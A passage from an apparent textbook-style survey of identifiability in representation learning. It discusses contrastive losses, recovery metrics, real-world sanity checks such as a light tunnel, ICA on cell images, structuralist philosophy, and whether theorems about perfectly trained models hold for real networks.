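The contrastive theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues assumes that the two members of a positive pair differ equally in every direction of the factor space. Nelson and colleagues point out that nobody can verify this without access to the true factors. However, the way people make positive pairs gives good reason to think it is false. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, observe that a typical crop, which may keep only a tiny area of a photograph, changes some factors drastically. Blurring changes the sharpness of objects moderately. Neither cropping nor blurring is meant to change the kind of object shown.

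Unequal variation matters because the loss rewards an encoder for matching the members of a pair. A factor that differs greatly between them helps little with this, so the encoder can drop it. In a simulation with ten factors, Rusak and colleagues made five vary more than the others within pairs. An encoder trained with the standard loss dropped those five almost completely, with an R² (the share of a factor's variance that a linear function of the representation explains) near 0.

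Their repair gives each factor its own concentration λ_i, so that the density of z̃ around z is proportional to

exp(−Σ_i λ_i (z̃_i − z_i)²).

The new loss, AnInfoNCE, measures the distance between two representations with a learned weight for each coordinate. Rusak and colleagues prove that an encoder minimising this loss recovers the factors up to rotations and reflections among those with equal λ. If every factor has a different λ, the encoder does not mix them. Unequal variation therefore helps identify the factors, as changing variances did in the iVAE theorem.

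AnInfoNCE, a correction to the standard loss, works well when its assumptions hold. Rusak and colleagues drew factors with ten different concentrations and turned them into images of handwritten digits. AnInfoNCE reached an R² of 99.7%, compared with 77.4% for the standard loss.

The true factors of ordinary photographs are unknown, so Rusak and colleagues measured how well a linear classifier could use the representation to detect alterations, such as a change in brightness. On CIFAR-10, average detection accuracy rose from 57.7% to 80.5% (guessing gives 50%), but accuracy at naming the object fell from 90.9% to 88.4%. On ImageNet, detection accuracy rose from 74.4% to 79.3%, and object-naming accuracy fell from 68.2% to 59.0%.

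To find the cause, Rusak and colleagues returned to the digits and changed only how they made the pairs. AnInfoNCE recovered the factors perfectly when the pairs were drawn from the assumed distribution, but its R² was only 0.44 when they were made by cropping and other standard alterations. In the second case, it was also again worse than the standard loss at classifying the digits. They then encoded the altered digits with a variational autoencoder. In its latent space, the members of a pair did not follow a Gaussian, and the distribution sometimes had two peaks. This counts against the assumption, although the test is only approximate because the autoencoder's latent variables stand in for the true factors. Rusak and colleagues know of no theorem that covers pairs made by such alterations.

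Using a single kind of alteration removes the conflict between recovery and accuracy on a set of rendered scenes, but it does not solve the problem for photographs. With only colour changes on CIFAR-10, object classification accuracy dropped from 90.9% to 48.6%.

On photographs, the version that keeps more information about the factors classifies less accurately. This undermines one argument for the first reading, that contrastive learning must recover the factors because its representations are so useful.

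### How researchers score recovery

Simulations avoid the problem of unknown factors, but a researcher still has to measure how well a representation matches them. Three scores are common:

- The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the score from the iVAE simulation, the average correlation between each factor and the one coordinate matched to it. It ignores signs and is meant for elementwise recovery.
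- *R²* is meant for linear recovery. It gives the same score whether or not the coordinates mix the factors.
- *DCI-D*, the disentanglement part of a set of scores called DCI, trains a predictor for each factor and records how much it relies on each coordinate. The score is 1 if every coordinate matters for at most one factor.

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) reviews 62 papers on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning, of which 25 relied on MCC, 9 on R² and 2 on DCI. It then tests these metrics on representations computed by formula from known factors. No training was involved, so any wrong score was due to the metric itself.

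Correlated factors can produce a false positive. Let z₁ and z₂ have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let the learned coordinates be 4z₁ + 3z₂ and 3z₁ + 4z₂. Both coordinates mix the factors in nearly equal parts, so elementwise recovery has clearly failed. The correlation between the first coordinate and z₁, and between the second and z₂, is

(4 + 3ρ)/√(25 + 24ρ).

For the same mixing, MCC rises from 0.80 when the factors are uncorrelated to 0.98 when their correlation ρ is 0.9. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues prove that MCC approaches 1 for mixed coordinates as the correlation approaches 1 or −1. (A coordinate equal to z₁ − z₂ is an exception, because its correlation with either factor shrinks to 0 as ρ approaches 1.) They recommend R² for correlated factors, but R² cannot establish elementwise recovery. DCI-D has the opposite fault to MCC and falls close to 0 even when the mixing is moderate.

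MCC can give a false negative when several coordinates jointly encode one factor. Suppose the factor is an angle θ, uniform between −180 and 180 degrees, and the learned coordinates are sin θ and cos θ. Together they determine the angle exactly and contain nothing else, but MCC matches each factor to only one coordinate. The correlation of θ with cos θ is 0 and with sin θ is √6/π, so the score is about 0.78. When Joshi, Saulus and colleagues spread each factor over ten coordinates, MCC fell to about 0.65, while DCI-D stayed near 1.

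MCC is also not lowered by factors that are missing from the representation. A representation with a single coordinate that copies one of ten factors scores 1, because the score is computed only over matched pairs.

Small samples can also inflate the MCC, because with many coordinates to choose from, some will correlate with a factor by chance. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise when there were half as many coordinates as samples. That figure probably comes from a very small sample, since their formula for the chance level is roughly √(2 log m / n) for m coordinates and n samples. For a language model with 4,096 coordinates and 400 samples, the formula gives about 0.2, which is still enough to make a weak result look meaningful. They advise reporting the score of a random representation for comparison.

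The simulations that support the first reading mostly avoid these problems, because they tend to use independent factors, as many coordinates as factors, and large samples. All three scores are reliable under those conditions. Scores for sparse autoencoders are less trustworthy, because the autoencoders have far more coordinates than there are known concepts and because concepts in text are often correlated.

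One of the problems, deciding which factors count as the true ones, cannot be solved by a better formula. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues describe a circuit with measurable temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. The resistance depends only on the temperature, and V = IR, so only two of the four quantities can vary freely. A representation that contains just T and I keeps all the information, but a researcher who lists all four as true factors will count two as missing. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues conclude that the right list depends on the task and cannot be determined from the representation.

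### A light tunnel with five known inputs

Simulated data usually follow the assumptions of the method being tested. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) instead tests methods on data from a physical system. The system is a light tunnel, a chamber with a coloured light source at one end, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and several light sensors. The factors are five computer-controlled settings: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters.

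The experimenters choose the settings, so they can give them any distribution that a method assumes. The only part they don't choose is the mixing function, which turns the settings into images and sensor readings. This function is fairly simple, and a small neural network can imitate the images convincingly. The brightness of an image depends mainly on the difference between the filter angles, but reflections at the edge of the image reveal each angle separately. A network trained with the true settings as labels recovered all five settings, so the images contain the necessary information.

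Gamella and colleagues tested one method from each of three families, including contrastive causal representation learning, which uses a separate dataset for an intervention on each factor. On images from a noise-free simulation of the tunnel, this method had an MCC of 0.891, and its causal graph was 2 edges away from the correct one. On 60,000 real images, the MCC was 0.285 and the graph was 7.6 edges away on average. The simulation differs from the tunnel mainly in its lack of noise, so Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise. In theory the method can handle noise that is added to the image, but in the tunnel the strength of the noise depends on the filter angles.

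A multiview method, which looks for factors shared by two kinds of measurement, did better in one case, recovering the three colours from the images and a set of sensor readings even though the readings violated one of its assumptions. It could not recover the filter angles from the images and an angle sensor, although the sensor measured the angle almost directly. The last method, CITRIS, uses time series and a record of which factor changed at each step. The average R² between its learned variables and the corresponding factors was 0.09 on the real data and 0.12 on the simulated data.

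The failures of the multiview method and CITRIS are hard to interpret. Neither did much better on the noise-free simulation, so false assumptions, imperfect training or both could be responsible. The contrastive result is clearer evidence of misspecification, because the same method succeeded without the noise. This violation is common, since every camera produces some noise.

Gamella and colleagues note that the experimenters imposed the causal relations between the tunnel's settings, so the test does not show whether assumptions about causal relations hold in nature. They also regard only failure as informative, because a method that works on a simple optical system may still fail on a cell or a climate.

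Results on photographs of a real robotic arm suggest something similar. Nelson and colleagues prove that an autoencoder followed by linear ICA nearly recovers the factors if they are independent and non-Gaussian, the data-generating process roughly preserves distances, and the autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly. They also scored how closely each coordinate came to encoding only one factor. Adding ICA raised this score from 0.34 to 0.79 on rendered images of simple shapes, but only from 0.42 to 0.44 on the photographs.

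For very simple images, one can check the distance condition by calculation. If a white square slides across a black background, small steps of equal size change the same number of pixels wherever the square is. Nobody can do this calculation for photographs without knowing how the factors produce them.

### Microscope images of cells

Nelson and colleagues also applied ICA to a problem in which the factors are unknown. In large biological screens, researchers alter cells, for instance by disabling a gene, then stain and photograph them to look for an effect. The photographs also vary for technical reasons, such as differences between microscopes or experiments, and researchers cannot record all of these differences. If the biological and technical factors are independent, ICA might separate them without labels.

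They took representations from OpenPhenom, an openly available model trained to fill in hidden parts of cell images. They whitened the representations, which makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives them equal variance, and then applied the rotation that ICA found. They trained a classifier to distinguish altered cells from untreated ones on 80% of the plates (the trays that hold the cells) and tested it on the rest, so it could not succeed by memorising quirks of particular plates.

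The control was a random rotation after whitening. Rotations don't lose information, so any difference in results between the random rotation and ICA's rotation must come from the choice of axes. The classifier used decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time, so they benefit when a single coordinate contains the relevant information.

The results below are AUROC values, which give the probability that the classifier ranks a random altered sample above a random untreated one. Guessing gives 0.5.

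| Gene | Original | Whitened | Whitened, ICA rotation | Whitened, random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYP11B1 | 0.663 | 0.692 | 0.709 | 0.678 |
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.725 |
| HCK | 0.670 | 0.693 | 0.711 | 0.668 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.679 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.792 |
| SRC | 0.660 | 0.694 | 0.706 | 0.676 |

ICA's rotation outperformed the random one for every gene, by 0.023 to 0.043, so its axes are better than arbitrary ones for this task. But whitening alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of the average improvement over the original representation. For PLK1, whose effect was already the easiest to detect, ICA added only 0.004 to whitening. Four of the six genes had only one experiment each.

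Nelson and colleagues then tested whether ICA had concentrated the biological information in fewer coordinates. They compared a classifier that used the most important quarter of the coordinates with one that used the rest. After ICA, the first classifier's AUROC was 38.6% higher than the second's. The difference was 33.2% after whitening alone, 28.7% after the random rotation and 16.3% in the original representation.

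This result would be expected if ICA had separated biological from technical factors, but it is indirect evidence. It does not show that the other coordinates contain the technical variation, or that any one coordinate corresponds to a biological process. The theorem also requires perfect reconstruction, which a model that fills in hidden parts of images is unlikely to achieve. The experiment is stronger evidence that ICA is useful in practice than that the theorem explains why it works.

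### The structuralist reply

Some researchers think the demand to verify the true factors rests on a misunderstanding. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues call the usual view "platonic" because it assumes that the world has one privileged description, which a good representation should match. They prefer *structuralism*, the philosophical position that science gives us knowledge of the relations between things rather than of the things themselves. They cite Henri Poincaré, who argued that the relations expressed in a theory's equations can survive a scientific revolution even if the entities the theory posited do not.

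In their view, identifiability theory is already structuralist in practice, because only what all members of an equivalence class share has empirical meaning. Latent variables are then a choice of coordinates. One can describe the same triangle in Cartesian or polar coordinates, and it makes no sense to ask which is the true description.

A structuralist still needs a way to say which representations are good. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues borrow the term *affordance* from the psychologist James Gibson, who used it for the actions that an environment makes possible for an agent. A researcher's affordances are the available interactions, such as collecting data under several conditions or intervening on the system. These interactions determine which variations the researcher can observe, and those variations rule out some candidate representations. An identifiability theorem describes the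 structure that the remaining candidates share, and its "ground-truth" variables serve only as reference points.

On this view, a representation of the house learned before the thermostat arrived contained all the distinctions that the earlier interactions supported, so it was not wrong.

ICA offers some support for this view because one can define it without latent variables, as the search for an invertible matrix W that makes the components of Wx as independent as possible. This definition refers only to the data x, while the latent-variable definition assumes that hidden sources s produced the data through x = As. The two are equivalent in the linear case, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues note that similar results hold in the nonlinear case under suitable definitions of independence. They also acknowledge that the latent-variable definition has the advantage of a natural causal interpretation,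 in which the sources produce the observations.

If the sources are optional, an assumption about the data-generating process needs another purpose. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues adopt a suggestion from Lachapelle and colleagues that the assumption specifies which features count as interesting. Someone who assumes independent factors is looking for independent features, while someone who assumes interventions is looking for features whose distributions shift when a researcher intervenes. In the house example, the first person would pick out the effect of the occupants and the second would pick out the room temperature, and neither would be wrong.

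### What the reply gives up

Treating an assumption as a statement of interest works well for linear ICA, because anyone can measure how independent the components of Wx are. It works less well for theorems about interventions, because the assumption that two environments differ only in the mechanism of one variable is a claim about the world, which a researcher's interests cannot make true. If the thermostat also switches on a fan that affects the sensors, the theorem's conclusion may fail. Whether image crops vary all factors equally is also a fact about the world. The structuralist no longer has to defend the existence of privileged factors, but still has to know what the available interactions do.

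In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a general objection to structuralism, arguing against Bertrand Russell that a purely structural claim about the world is almost empty. If all we know is that some things stand in relations with a certain structure, any collection with enough members will satisfy the claim, because we can always define relations that fit. Similarly, in nonlinear ICA, the percentile construction turns any two continuous measurements into independent components, so the claim that data have *some* independent nonlinear components is true of practically any data.

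The affordance view answers Newman's objection by tying relations to particular interactions, such as turning a thermostat or holding a magnet near iron, which rules out arbitrary relations. This gives structural claims real content, but the content comes from knowing what a thermostat or a magnet is. The resulting position is more modest than realism about every latent variable, but it still requires knowledge beyond structure.

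The failures in the light tunnel also count as failures for a structuralist, who requires a method to find something invariant. When Gamella and colleagues changed only the random start, the contrastive method produced very different causal graphs from the same real images, so there was no stable structure to interpret, whether or not true factors exist.

Structuralism can support some kinds of scientific discovery. In the microscopy experiment, a biologist could learn that disabling a gene has a detectable effect on new plates without deciding whether any coordinate is a real biological factor. New instruments can also reveal distinctions that earlier data could not support. Structuralists have more difficulty justifying predictions about new kinds of interaction. Someone who believes that a coordinate represents the room's temperature can predict that opening a window in winter will lower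 it, even if no window was ever open in the data. If the coordinate only summarises past interactions, there is no such reason to expect a particular change. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues ask for structure that is stable across environments, but researchers can check this stability only in environments they have already tried.

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, take a position between the two. They keep the latent causal variables but treat a learned representation as a set of measurements of them, judged by how useful they are for a specific causal task. In their account, identifying a variable is necessary but not sufficient for replacing it with its learned version in a causal analysis, such as estimating the average effect of a treatment.

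The substitution can make a beneficial treatment appear harmful. Suppose half of the untreated patients have a health score of 0 and half have a score of 3, while all treated patients have a score of 2. The treatment raises the average from 1.5 to 2. A representation that is identifiable elementwise might contain the cube of the score, since cubing is invertible. The average of the cubed scores is 13.5 for untreated patients and 8 for treated patients, so the treatment appears to reduce health.

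As with the thermometer readings in the house, measuring the real health score of a few patients would reveal the correct scale. It would also test whether the learned coordinate tracks health at all, which analysis of the original data alone could not establish. A researcher can run this check only if they already suspect what the hidden variable is and can measure it directly.

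## Do theorems about perfectly trained models hold for real ones?

A trained network may not satisfy a theorem's assumption about training, even if the dataset satisfies all its assumptions about the world. Most identifiability theorems assume that a model has reached the exact minimum of its loss on unlimited data. Real training runs use finite data and stop short of the minimum, so two copies of a language model trained from different random starts will give slightly different probabilities to almost every token. The linear theorem of Roeder and colleagues requires equal probabilities, so strictly it does not apply to these two copies.

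A 2024 workshop paper, *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability*, treats this as one of two key obstacles to explaining why different networks have similar representations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that models whose outputs are nearly equal, by the usual measure of closeness, need not have nearly equivalent representations.

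### Close outputs, different representations

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one input x and two models with probabilities p and p′, it is

Σ_y p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)],

which one then averages over inputs. If p is the true distribution, this average is exactly the amount by which the second model's cross-entropy loss exceeds the minimum. A small KL divergence from the truth is therefore what successful training achieves.

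A small example shows how it can mislead. Classifiers A and B sort pictures into cats, dogs, trucks and ships, and each represents a picture with two coordinates. Each classifier also has a vector of length ρ for each label, and its four label vectors point a quarter turn apart. Going round the circle, their order is cat, dog, truck, ship in A and cat, truck, dog, ship in B. Both classifiers put every picture at distance 1 from the origin, in the direction of the vector for its correct label.

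For a picture of a cat, model A gives "cat" a score of ρ, "dog" and "ship" a score of 0, and "truck" a score of −ρ. In model B, "dog" and "truck" trade scores. The KL divergence between the models works out as

ρ(1 − e^(−ρ)) / (e^ρ + 2 + e^(−ρ)),

and by symmetry it is the same for pictures of the other three kinds. It shrinks quickly as the label vectors grow:

| Length ρ | Probability of "cat" in both models | KL divergence | Log-odds of "dog" against "truck" in A | The same log-odds in B |
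|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90.7% | 0.13 | 3 | −3 |
| 5 | 98.7% | 0.033 | 5 | −5 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 0.00045 | 10 | −10 |

The representations do not depend on ρ, and no linear map relates A's to B's. In A, the vectors for a cat and a truck point in opposite directions and add up to zero. In B they are at right angles and add up to (1, 1), and a linear map cannot send zero to (1, 1). A linear probe could therefore tell animals from vehicles in A but not in B, where cats lie opposite dogs and trucks lie opposite ships, so no straight line separates cats and dogs from trucks and ships.

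Both models satisfy the diversity condition, so if their probabilities were exactly equal, their representations would be linearly related. The proof of that theorem recovers a representation from the log-odds, and it uses those of unlikely labels as much as those of likely ones. The KL divergence, however, weights each disagreement by the probability of the label. When "dog" and "truck" are both very unlikely, the models can disagree completely about which is likelier while adding almost nothing to the divergence. The last two columns of the table show that this disagreement grows as the divergence approaches zero.

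Nielsen and colleagues prove the general result that, when there are more labels than coordinates, two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence and representations that are far from linearly related. Like the four-label example, their construction permutes the label vectors and moves the clusters of inputs with them. In that example, the permutation preserves one direction (cats and ships against dogs and trucks), so the average canonical correlation is 0.5. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, the average canonical correlation never rose above 0.001, even as they lengthened the label vectors from 3 to 18 and the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001.

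A corollary shows that when each training example has one correct label, as in ordinary training sets, two models can both have a cross-entropy loss arbitrarily close to zero and still have representations that are far from linearly related. The loss never reaches zero, because it can always fall further if the label vectors grow. No model is therefore at an exact minimum, and a theorem about models at the minimum does not apply. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that the theorem about recovering factors through ordinary classification may need further assumptions to guarantee similar representations in practice. That theorem assumes that classes overlap, so that the true probabilities are never exactly 0 or 1. In the simulations supporting it, recovery of the factors was worse when the classes overlapped less.

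### A distance that counts unlikely labels

To get a positive result, Nielsen and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with what they call the *log-likelihood variance distance*. For each label y, let s_y be the standard deviation, across inputs, of the log-odds of y against a reference label in the first model, and s′_y the same quantity in the second. The main part of the distance is the largest value, over labels, of

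the standard deviation across inputs of [log p(y | x)/s_y − log p′(y | x)/s′_y],

together with the same expression for the reference label. Another part compares the models in the same way with the roles of inputs and labels exchanged. Two small extra terms compare the scaling factors themselves, so that the distance is zero only for equal distributions.

This distance weights disagreements on all labels equally, whereas the KL divergence weights each by the label's probability. Dividing by s_y also cancels the length of the label vectors. In the simulation, the distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell by almost four orders of magnitude.

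The theorem is that if this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the two models' representations, after each is multiplied by Lᵀ, is at most 2Mε. Here L is the matrix of label differences and M is the number of coordinates. Dissimilarity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the multiplied representations, after rescaling, are from being rotations of each other. The entries of Lᵀf(x) are the model's log-odds, so the theorem bounds the dissimilarity between two sets of log-odds. Recovering the representation f(x) from the log-odds requires inverting L, which can magnify small errors if the label differences are nearly dependent.

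The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two coordinates but about 0.00065 for the 768 coordinates of the smallest GPT-2. The distance also depends on the label with the worst disagreement among all the labels but one, which for a language model could be a token that hardly ever occurs. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose and conjecture that a sufficiently diverse subset of the labels would be enough.

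### Retrained image classifiers

To look for permuted clusters in practice, they then trained image classifiers on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, using two-dimensional representations that could be plotted. Images of each category formed a cluster. Some clusters, such as "truck" and "automobile", were neighbours in every run, but others changed position between runs. In one network the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their average canonical correlation was only 0.55.

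Nielsen and colleagues see the same mechanism here as in their proof. The permutation of clusters does resemble it, but the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, which is not small. When labels are drawn from one network's predictions, the other network assigns them about a third as much probability, on geometric average. The networks' predictions therefore differed a good deal, and the experiment mainly confirms that equal losses do not imply equal predictions. The distance between the networks under the new measure was about 1.55, far above 0.25, so the new theorem has no consequences for them either.

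The stable neighbours matter as much as the unstable ones. When a network gives both "truck" and "automobile" a substantial probability for a picture, the KL divergence penalises differences between models in the log-odds of the two labels. Nearly equal outputs should therefore constrain representations more tightly when several labels are plausible. In language, the next word is often uncertain, though Nielsen and colleagues point out that only a few tokens are plausible in most contexts. The net effect in a large language model is an empirical question that experiments on classifiers with two-dimensional representations cannot settle.

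A second experiment, in which networks classified points in the plane by their direction from the origin, gives some grounds for optimism. Nielsen and colleagues trained twenty networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, and kept those with an accuracy above 90%. Wider networks were closer to each other in the new distance, with less variation between pairs, and had more similar representations. Closeness and similarity increased together even where the bound was too loose to require it. This fits the earlier finding of Roeder and colleagues that agreement increases with network size. Larger networks, or the way they are trained, seem to favour solutions that agree, but neither theorem explains why.

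### Earlier layers and distorted distances

The results so far concern the last layer, where a linear function turns the representation into scores. The near-identifiability theorem of Nelson and colleagues applies to middle layers. It requires all optimal versions of a network to have the same outputs, which is true, for example, when the loss is the mean squared error, because the best prediction is then the average target for each input. The later layers must also be smooth and injective and change small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L (the *locally bi-Lipschitz* condition), and the representations must fill a convex region.

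The proof compares two optimal versions, (f, g) and (f′, g′), where f stands for the earlier layers and g for the later ones. Their outputs are equal, so g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)). One can therefore get from one representation to the other by running g forwards and then g′ backwards:

f′(x) = g′⁻¹(g(f(x))).

Each of the two steps changes a small distance by a factor of at most 1 + L, so together they change it by a factor of at most (1 + L)². Convexity extends this to large distances, so no distance changes by more than (2L + L²)Δ, where Δ is the largest distance between any two representations. A result from geometry shows that a map that nearly preserves all distances must be close to a rigid motion (a combination of a rotation, a reflection and a shift). This gives the error bound already mentioned, ε = c_D √(2L + L²) Δ, where c_D depends only on the number of coordinates D.

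The constant c_D is large. Nelson and colleagues give c₃ as about 18.8, and their formula gives larger values in higher dimensions. With three coordinates, the guaranteed error is smaller than the diameter Δ only if L is below about 0.0014. If the later layers stretched or shrank small distances by up to 10%, the bound would be roughly nine diameters, which is too large to rule anything out. The theorem thus identifies low distortion as a property that should make middle layers reproducible, but it does not predict how reproducible they are in a realistic network.

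Because L is hard to measure, Nelson and colleagues argue only indirectly that the condition is plausible. They cite evidence that common techniques such as weight decay, residual connections and some kinds of normalisation keep a network's stretching factors close to 1. They also mention work by Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024) that requires low distortion only on average, and guarantees a small error only on average. This weaker requirement may be more realistic for large networks, which are likely to distort some inputs badly.

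In small networks, researchers can at least control the distortion. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders on images of handwritten digits, compressing each image to two numbers. Only the activation function in the decoders' layers could distort distances. It multiplies negative values by a constant α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the network is linear and preserves distances, and smaller values allow more distortion. As the measured distortion fell, the two representations matched more closely after the best rigid alignment, even though the autoencoders did not reconstruct the images perfectly. The experiment supports the direction of the theorem, but two coordinates are far fewer than most useful representations have.

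The "near" in near-identifiability refers to the error ε, which comes from distortion in the later layers. The theorem still requires both networks to be exactly optimal. The theorem of Nielsen and colleagues allows unequal outputs but covers only the last layer, so neither result covers two real language models compared at a middle layer. Even in perfectly trained language models, the last layer is unique only up to a linear map. The argument then gives rigid agreement at earlier layers only if that map also roughly preserves distances.

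### Four pairs of trained models

Nelson and colleagues also measured agreement between existing models trained independently on the same data. They compared two copies of the small language model Pythia-160M, two copies of the image classifier ResNet-18, and two pairs of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of their input. The models in one of the autoencoder pairs differed in size.

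For each pair, they looked for the transformation that best mapped one representation onto the other in each of three increasingly flexible classes. Permutations could only reorder coordinates and flip their signs. Rigid transformations could also rotate them and change the overall scale, and linear transformations could mix them in any way. The numbers are the average distance remaining between matching representations after the mapping, as a fraction of the largest distance between any two representations in the model.

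| Pair | Permutation | Rigid | Linear | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

Nelson and colleagues describe the linear alignment of the language models as excellent, but the error of 0.131 is hard to judge because it is a fraction of the largest distance between two representations. That distance may be much larger than a typical one, so 13% of it could be a substantial part of the usual variation. The table doesn't include the error of a map that always predicts the average representation, which would be a useful baseline. The scores also come from the models' training data, where one would expect the models to agree best.

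Only the masked autoencoders test the claim about nonlinear later layers, because the measurements for Pythia and ResNet-18 come from the layer just before the final linear one. For both autoencoder pairs, a rigid transformation leaves roughly half the error of the best permutation, as expected if the theorem's conditions approximately hold. A general linear map leaves less than half the error of the rigid transformation, so much of the remaining difference is stretching along some directions, which a rigid transformation cannot undo. Perhaps the later layers distort distances considerably, but in a similar way everywhere. These models seem to agree more closely than the theorem would suggest, but only up to a larger class of transformations than the rigid ones.

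The last column concerns the rotation that the theorem leaves undetermined. A second theorem by Nelson and colleagues shows that independent component analysis (ICA) can remove it. Whitening each representation reduces any leftover linear map to a rotation or reflection, and applying ICA to each model separately then fixes the axes. If the original representations agreed up to a linear map with error ε, the new ones agree up to order and sign with error Kε + K′ε², where K and K′ depend on the spread of the representations and on the ICA objective. The theorem does not require the components to be truly independent, but it does require the ICA objective to have a sharp optimum that is unique up to order and sign. Otherwise, a small difference between two models could lead to quite different axes.

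In practice, ICA reduced the ambiguity but left much of it. The gap between the permutation and rigid columns is the error that a rotation fitted using both models could remove. ICA, which uses only one model at a time, closed 25% of this gap for Pythia, 59% and 38% for the masked autoencoders, and 40% for ResNet-18. Labeling a single coordinate and finding it again in a retrained copy requires a small error in the ICA column, but in all four pairs that error is well above the one in the rigid column.

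### Two networks that draw the same skull

In these pairs, the same training procedure produced both models. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) instead compared networks produced in very different ways. Each network draws a single picture by taking a pixel's position as input and giving its colour as output, so one can also draw a picture of any neuron's activation across all possible inputs.

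On the website Picbreeder, people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, with no fixed target. One network produced this way draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote it as a standard layered network that performs the same computation. They then trained a second network of the same design from random weights to reproduce the skull, using stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method. The two networks draw effectively identical pictures.

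The two networks differ internally. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patches, and the two sides do not appear symmetric until the output layer. Changing one weight of the evolved network can open the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing one weight of the trained network distorts the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained version a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network uses separate mechanisms to produce the two halves of the skull, even though they have the same shape, and entangled because features that should vary independently affect each other. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations,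 perhaps also in large models.

Linear identifiability would still hold if the trained network contained the same features along rotated axes. Kumar and colleagues think that unlikely, because the network's neurons contain fine, irregular patterns that look little like a skull. They also looked at the principal components, which do not depend on the original axes, and varied the weights in random directions. The trained network still showed signs of fracture, while the evolved one still changed in meaningful ways.

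This looks like a counterexample to the theorem of Nelson and colleagues. The target picture is the evolved network's own output, so the evolved weights have zero loss, and the trained network's loss is very close to zero. The theorem covers all minimisers, whatever method produced them. If its conditions held with a tiny L, corresponding layers of the two networks would have to match up to a rigid motion, apart from a small discrepancy due to imperfect training.

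The symmetry of the skull shows which conditions fail. Near the middle of a symmetric picture, a small step to the left or right hardly changes the colour. If a hidden layer still responds to such a step, the layers after it must shrink the difference almost to nothing, so L is very large there. Away from the middle, two mirror-image pixels may have exactly the same colour. If a hidden layer gives them different representations, the later layers map both to the same output, so they are not injective and the theorem does not apply. The skull is not perfectly symmetric, so both kinds of failure are possible in different places. The example is consistent with the theorem in both cases, because the theorem gives no useful guarantee for these networks.

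That defence limits where the theorem applies, because many useful networks discard information in the same way. Suppose that an image classifier gives almost the same probabilities to a dog on grass and a dog on sand. If its early layers distinguish grass from sand, its later layers must shrink or erase the difference. The low-distortion condition is therefore least plausible for networks whose task is to ignore some differences between inputs, and more plausible for autoencoders, which have to reproduce details such as the grass.

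The skulls are weaker evidence about retraining, because Kumar and colleagues compare an evolved network with a trained one, and two networks trained by gradient descent might resemble each other much more. The experiments on single weights measure how a network's computations change when a weight is altered, whereas identifiability theorems concern only the numbers the network computes with its existing weights. For large language models, the argument is mostly by analogy. In one behavioural example, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials but failed every time on the same sum with chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that its arithmetic depended on the objects it was counting, but an old model's errors on one sum reveal little about its internal representations. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can fade as models grow, but add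 that fracture could persist inside a model whose behaviour is flawless.

### Finite data and the path of training

Identifiability theory offers little guidance on how much data is enough. Reizinger and colleagues write in their position paper that the field has almost no finite-sample analysis. One exception they cite is Lyu and Fu's (2022) work on nonlinear ICA, which analyses the data diversity requirement for finite samples. Reizinger and colleagues ask whether such results could lead to practical advice on dataset size and diversity.

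The size and diversity of a dataset are easy to confuse, because larger datasets usually come from more varied sources, but they play different roles in the theorems. The iVAE theorem requires a minimum number of distinct conditions, such as time segments with different variances, and even a billion observations from too few conditions cannot make up for the missing ones. Reizinger and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether a bigger dataset improves a model through its size or only because it is more diverse. If diversity is responsible, collecting more of the same kind of data would do little for identifiability.

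Batch size raises a similar problem. The contrastive theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues compares each pair with infinitely many unrelated observations, whereas a real training step uses a limited batch. Batch size affects results in practice, but Reizinger and colleagues know of no theoretical results about this effect. They suggest a comparison with DIET, the method that treats every example as its own class, because DIET computes its loss over the whole dataset and also has an identifiability theorem.

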